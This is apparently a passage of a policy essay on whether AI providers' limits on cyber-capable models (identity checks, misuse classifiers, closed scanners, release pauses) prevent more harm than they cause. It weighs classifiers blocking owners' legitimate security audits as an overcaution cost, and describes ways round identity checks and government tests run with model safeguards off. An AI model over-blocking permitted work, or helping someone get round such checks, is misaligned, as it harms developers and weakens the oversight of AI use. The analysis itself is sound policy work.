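In a ten-person firm, an owner or administrator applies for everyone. They give the firm's legal name, address and registration number, show their own ID and confirm that the firm meets the security requirements. On a Team plan, Defense Access then applies to every user. Anthropic treats a firm's Claude plan and its API account as separate organisations, so the firm can apply only for the Team plan its developers use and leave out the API account it uses to draft customers' payment reminders. If the firm audits its code through the API, it must create a separate workspace for the audits.

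A ten-person software firm probably can't get Red Team Access. It would need a named testing team, background checks, control over staff devices and network traffic, and proof of a security programme, such as an ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. Few firms that size have all of these. A firm that hires outside penetration testers doesn't need the access itself, because Anthropic wants the testers to apply.

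The effort is more often worthwhile for this firm, since one application covers ten people and the firm needs regular audits for its regular releases. Retention is the main obstacle if a contract forbids the firm from letting outsiders store a client's code.

### What an identity check can't establish

A passport proves a developer's identity, but not that they own the code. Whoever stole the invoicing application's source code could apply under their own name, describe honest security work and later upload the stolen files. Neither company describes a step in which applicants prove ownership of each codebase. OpenAI says users are responsible for keeping an agent within the authorized scope, and recommends checking each proposed action against that scope before it runs.

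Verification may still discourage the thief, who would leave a real name and a record of the audit with the provider. But the record does little to protect the invoices if investigators read it only after the theft, and someone who expects no prosecution at home has less to fear. An insider is even harder to catch, because an employee with Defense Access could audit the code with authorization and then use a flaw they find to steal customers' data.

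Stronger sign-in reduces account theft but doesn't end it. OpenAI's hardware key protects only the sign-in step, so malware on the developer's laptop could still send requests through an open session.

Identity checks also exclude some honest people. Daybreak isn't available in every region, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, and applicants must be at least 18. Anthropic requires an undamaged, unexpired physical ID, which some developers don't have. When an organisation applies, Anthropic also considers the laws where it operates and whether someone could force it to hand over access, so a firm can be rejected for reasons it can't change. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

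OpenAI removed Blue access from some individuals because of a fault in its verification process and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the power these companies now have to help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A small developer who is turned down can appeal only to the company that rejected them.

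### Other ways to tell owners from attackers

Account history could supply some of the missing evidence. A developer who has worked on the same invoicing code for two years probably didn't steal it. Providers already use history to restrict users. OpenAI suspends accounts after suspicious activity, and GPT-6 Astra can be stricter with users it has flagged. Providers could also use history to loosen limits for long-standing customers working on their own projects, though this is only a proposal made here. It would spare honest developers the paperwork, but it wouldn't help new customers and would make old accounts more valuable to steal.

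Another possibility, still only a proposal, is to unlock audits for developers who prove they control the system. The provider could give the developer a random code to place in the domain's DNS settings, which only someone who controls the domain can change. Anthropic already uses this kind of check to set up single sign-on for companies, and it asks cloud customers to run a command that proves they administer the account they want to link.

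Proving control would work better for live servers than for source code. Someone who has stolen a firm's invoicing code can copy it into a new repository and prove control of that, but they can't change the DNS settings of the firm's real domain. A provider could therefore allow active tests on a verified domain and refuse them elsewhere. The check wouldn't help with a developer's local copy, which has no public domain.

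Closed scanning products partly avoid the need to verify identity by limiting what the user receives. Claude Security, which is in public beta for customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, has scanned with Mythos 5 since August. The customer selects a repository and gets a list of flaws, each with a category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic charges its normal rates for the scan.

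To apply a fix interactively, the developer opens Claude Code, which uses the models the organisation already has. The ordinary classifiers could therefore apply again during the repair, when the conversation includes a description of the flaw.

OpenAI has a similar tool, a Daybreak plugin for Codex that scans code, investigates findings and prepares patches. It appears to need no separate approval. In the guide *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*, jakubfras also says that developers can start scanning code they own without joining an enterprise programme. For a solo developer, the plugin may be a better first step than a hardware key and an identity check.

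A thief can do less with a closed scanner than with direct access to the model, but the scanner's report alone is enough to exploit a flaw as simple as the missing ownership check.

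## Does the restriction prevent more harm than it causes?

Classifiers, identity checks and closed scanners all place some of the cost of stopping attackers on honest developers. The case for accepting that cost, put together from statements by Anthropic and government testers, rests on four premises:

1. The strongest models greatly increase what attackers can do.
2. Limits on those models keep this ability from attackers, at least for a time.
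3. Defenders lose little, because they can still search source code, get answers from a weaker model and apply for verified access.
4. Finding flaws is no longer the main shortage in security, so restricting it costs defenders less than it once would have.

If all four are true, throttling very probably prevents more harm than it causes. They are much more likely to be true for a browser or a widely used library than for something like the invoicing application.

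### What the strongest models add for attackers

In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting flaws. More recent tests by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, suggest that models' attack skills are still improving quickly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network has stronger controls than an earlier AISI network, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

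AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what an attacker could do without them. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

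The case that led to the June export controls is evidence against the first premise. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. So the government restricted two models over help that customers could have got from a much weaker one.

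Anthropic wanted the controls lifted, so it had a reason to conclude that the flaws were ordinary. It also doesn't say whether it told the weaker models where to look, which would have made the flaws much easier to find.

Supporters of the limits can accept Anthropic's finding because they worry more about rare flaws and working exploits, where models do differ. When Cloudflare ran other leading models on its own code, they found many of the same bugs as Mythos Preview. But the other models tended to stop after describing a bug, while Mythos Preview could often work out whether an attacker could combine it with others into a real attack.

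AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found a similar gap in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and asked for exploits. On average, the most capable models turned 20 of the flaws into exploits that let an attacker run any code they chose. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model they had tested, did this for none, although it often got part of the way.

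The first premise is therefore well supported for browsers and company networks but weak for the invoicing application, because finding the missing ownership check also reveals the whole attack.

There is also little sign so far of a surge in attacks on newly discovered flaws. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck discussed data for the first half of 2026. Far more flaws were publicly recorded than before, but the number that attackers exploited was not growing from year to year. The podcast's hosts see this as a sign of hype. It could also mean that the limits were working, or that attackers needed more time. These counts also miss many attacks on private applications, since a missing check in one firm's invoicing product would rarely get a public record.

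### Whether the limits keep the ability from attackers

Anthropic says that releasing Mythos to selected organisations first gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. The limits on its public models serve the same purpose. They can prevent harm even if they only delay attackers, as long as defenders fix flaws in the meantime.

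One objection to the restriction is that attackers can use open-weight models instead. IBM engineer Jeff Crume says in the company's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, "One set of responsible players will put in guardrails, another set won't." Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests of open-weight models. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

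Limiting Mythos would achieve very little if an open-weight model had the same cyber skills. AISI's tests, published in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), do not support that for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the IBM article describes as level with Mythos on benchmarks. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

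AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore partly make up for a weaker model by running it more times, though extra attempts don't help with a step the model can't do at all.

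If the gap stayed the same, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview, announced in April, between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Because it came out only three months after Mythos Preview, its lower score is consistent with a gap of four months or a much longer one.

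Attackers are already using both open-weight and commercial models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use agent software built for penetration testers, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* adds that Russian hackers adapt and retrain open models.

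The resellers presumably sell access to commercial models, which suggests that some attackers still find these models worth paying for. Anthropic's account bans also show that some attackers use Claude directly. None of these reports gives the share of attacks that rely on each kind of model, so it's hard to say how many attackers the limits delay.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the costs and benefits of holding back AI models, recommends establishing who a restriction would delay, what else they could use, how much ability they would gain, and what protection defenders can put in place by when, before claiming that the restriction gives defenders more time.

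How much harm the limits prevent depends on the attacker. They probably delay a moderately skilled criminal who wants a browser exploit by months, because open-weight models can't yet write one reliably. They delay an intelligence service with its own experts and retrained models much less. They barely delay someone looking for missing ownership checks in small web applications, who can already use an open-weight model for this.

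Small applications are a common target for this last kind of attacker. The NCSC says none of the weaknesses exploited in the recent attacks are new. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists leaked passwords, badly configured infrastructure and weaknesses in APIs. The missing check on invoices could easily be one of these API weaknesses. The security firm Infrawatch has found such attack tools running on 8,105 machines, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

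Limits on the strongest models do little to protect a firm with this kind of flaw, because attackers can already find it with weaker models. The firm is safer only if it finds and fixes the flaw before they do.

### What defenders lose

The alternatives cited by supporters of the limits help large organisations more than small ones, because Mythos scans require an Enterprise plan and a developer who rarely does security work may not qualify for verified access. Haigh advises organisations to find and fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours, not days. A developer who must wait days for approval can't do this with the restricted model, although the approval would help with later audits.

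Small teams also find it harder to do without proof that a flaw is real. Cloudflare says that AI models report flaws whether or not the code has any, and that doubtful findings vastly outnumber solid ones. Dismissing the doubtful ones takes time. Cloudflare has built several stages of checks to deal with this, and it says that findings with a working proof saved a lot of effort. A two-person firm has nobody to sort through a long list of possible flaws, so it loses more when a classifier stops the model from proving which ones are real.

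Automated agents are at a further disadvantage because they can't explain who owns the code, although explanations didn't reliably help in recent tests. The size of the overall loss is uncertain because researchers have measured how often blocks interrupt work, but not how many flaws stay in developers' code as a result.

A block can also itself hint that code contains a flaw.

Supporters might add that a blocked developer can finish the audit with an open-weight model, as Õunapuu did with GLM. But this weakens the second premise, because if GLM can help the owner prove and fix the flaw, it can also help an attacker exploit it.

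The second and third premises can both be true when the substitute is good at finding and repairing flaws but bad at exploiting them. This seems to be the case for memory errors in browsers, where weaker models often find the flaw but can't build the exploit. Blocking help with the exploit then greatly hinders an attacker, while the owner can still find and patch the error, though with less certainty about how serious it is. The missing ownership check is different, because a weaker model helps the owner and the attacker equally.

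### Finding flaws and fixing them

If security teams already know of more flaws than they can fix, a limit on finding more should do little harm. Anthropic has said that verifying and patching flaws are now the bottleneck, but it has not used this argument to defend its limits.

The clearest figures come from Garrity's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists those that the company's models and partners have found in other people's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the ledger contained 5,276 valid, distinct flaws on 2 November. Anthropic had reported all but 193 of them to maintainers, who had fixed 217, or about 4% of those reported. The other 4,866 reported flaws were not yet marked as fixed.

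The share is low partly because many of the reports are new. In September, VulnCheck (2026) had counted 202 fixed flaws and 2,096 that were reported but not confirmed as fixed. Over about the next two months, the number not confirmed as fixed more than doubled, while the number fixed rose by only 15, to 217. But even if all 217 fixes were for flaws reported by September, maintainers would have fixed only about a tenth of those flaws. Some fixes may be missing from the ledger, but probably too few to raise the share much.

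Maintainers also receive incorrect reports. Daniel Stenberg of cURL got 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and he had confirmed six as low severity. Anthropic says more than 94% of the findings it has checked are real, but Garrity questions how that figure accounts for duplicates and withdrawn reports.

The backlog is a good reason not to send maintainers more reports about code they have no time to fix. At present, a provider could probably restrict mass searches of other people's software without doing much damage to defence.

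The same figures are evidence against restricting owners, who don't have to persuade a stranger to act on a report. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* shows some of the contrast in results up to May. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its own browser, Firefox. Customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down.

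These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, who have an interest in presenting successful examples. Mozilla also has a professional security team, and Techzine doesn't report how many flaws Claude Security's customers found but didn't fix. A small firm would not do as well as Mozilla, but it is still much better placed to fix its own invoicing code than a volunteer is to deal with dozens of unexpected reports.

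The difference matters for the second premise too, because a delay protects only the people who fix their software before it ends. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws that older models miss, and attackers get an equally good open-weight model five months later. If owners have fixed 900 of the flaws by then, 100 remain for attackers to find. If owners have fixed 40, or 4%, which is close to the share in Anthropic's ledger, 960 remain and the delay has mostly postponed the harm.

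Limits that interrupt owners while they confirm and repair flaws therefore waste some of the time the limits are supposed to provide. Anthropic seems to recognise the general problem, since it has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help patch open-source software, automate that work or try new security approaches.

### The pause on new releases

A third option, besides releasing a model with strict or looser filters, is to hold it back. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

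The pause is separate from a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model, which the company announced at the same time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the delay is meant to allow time for staffing and technical changes, including better protection against model theft.

Amodei argues more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers' choices largely determine how dangerous AI is. For example, whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack depends on its safeguards and how its developer tests them. A company therefore has a reason to wait if its safeguards fall behind.

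The pause suggests that the wider safety margin Anthropic relied on for Fable 5 is no longer enough. An attack that gets through does more harm when the model is more capable, and Anthropic has apparently decided that its current classifiers can't offer an acceptable balance for its newest models.

Amodei's statement doesn't make clear whether the classifiers let through too many attacks or would have to block too much legitimate work. His reference to the standard that more capable models require fits the first reading better. If so, the next models may not be more lenient with audits, although the drop in blocks on Fable 5.2 suggests that better classifiers can also help honest users.

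A pause also makes every customer wait for the new model and costs Anthropic revenue, whereas a wider margin mostly affects people who do security work. The developer of the invoicing application loses almost nothing by waiting, because existing models can already find a missing ownership check. Someone who maintains a complicated image library may lose more, since the new model might find errors that current ones miss.

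However, attackers do not have to wait for Anthropic. Its rivals still sell strong models, and the makers of open-weight models can use a pause to catch up. A pause is therefore more useful if defenders have access to the new model during it, as selected organisations did with Mythos Preview.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the announcement. It points out that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had already come out on 9 November, shortly before Anthropic's stock market launch, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to the filters, because developers can't see what standard Anthropic wants its classifiers to meet and so can't judge whether a pause or a block was necessary.

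### Disagreements about facts and about who should pay

Some people who disagree about throttling disagree about the facts. For example, the security researcher Tim Becker claims that blocks don't stop sophisticated attackers. Providers could help test this by reporting how many banned attackers had been attempting tasks that open-weight models could not do, and AISI could repeat its comparison with newer models.

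Even if everyone agreed on how much harm the restriction prevents and causes, some could still object to who bears the risk. Suppose the limits prevented ten serious attacks a year on widely used software, but left 200 small web applications with a flaw that their owners would otherwise have fixed. The ten attacks might well have done more damage in total than the 200 flaws. But the customers who use the small applications would bear a risk for other people's benefit, without having agreed to it and usually without knowing about it.

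One view is that the restriction is acceptable because society often imposes small burdens on many people to prevent a disaster. People accept airport security for this reason, although almost none of them are dangerous. Õunapuu disagrees, objecting to needing approval when criminals with open-weight models don't. The objection partly assumes that criminals lose nothing by using those models, which is a factual question. It is also about fairness, which a better estimate of the number of attacks prevented would not settle.

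Providers can change who bears the burden of the restriction without giving attackers much more help. They could offer closed scans to customers on cheaper plans, or accept control of a domain as evidence when a developer has no record of security work. They could also let unverified users prove simple flaws that any model could exploit. The first two changes would require spending on computing and staff. The third would cost very little, but the provider would risk blame if someone used its model in an attack, even if an open-weight model would have worked just as well.
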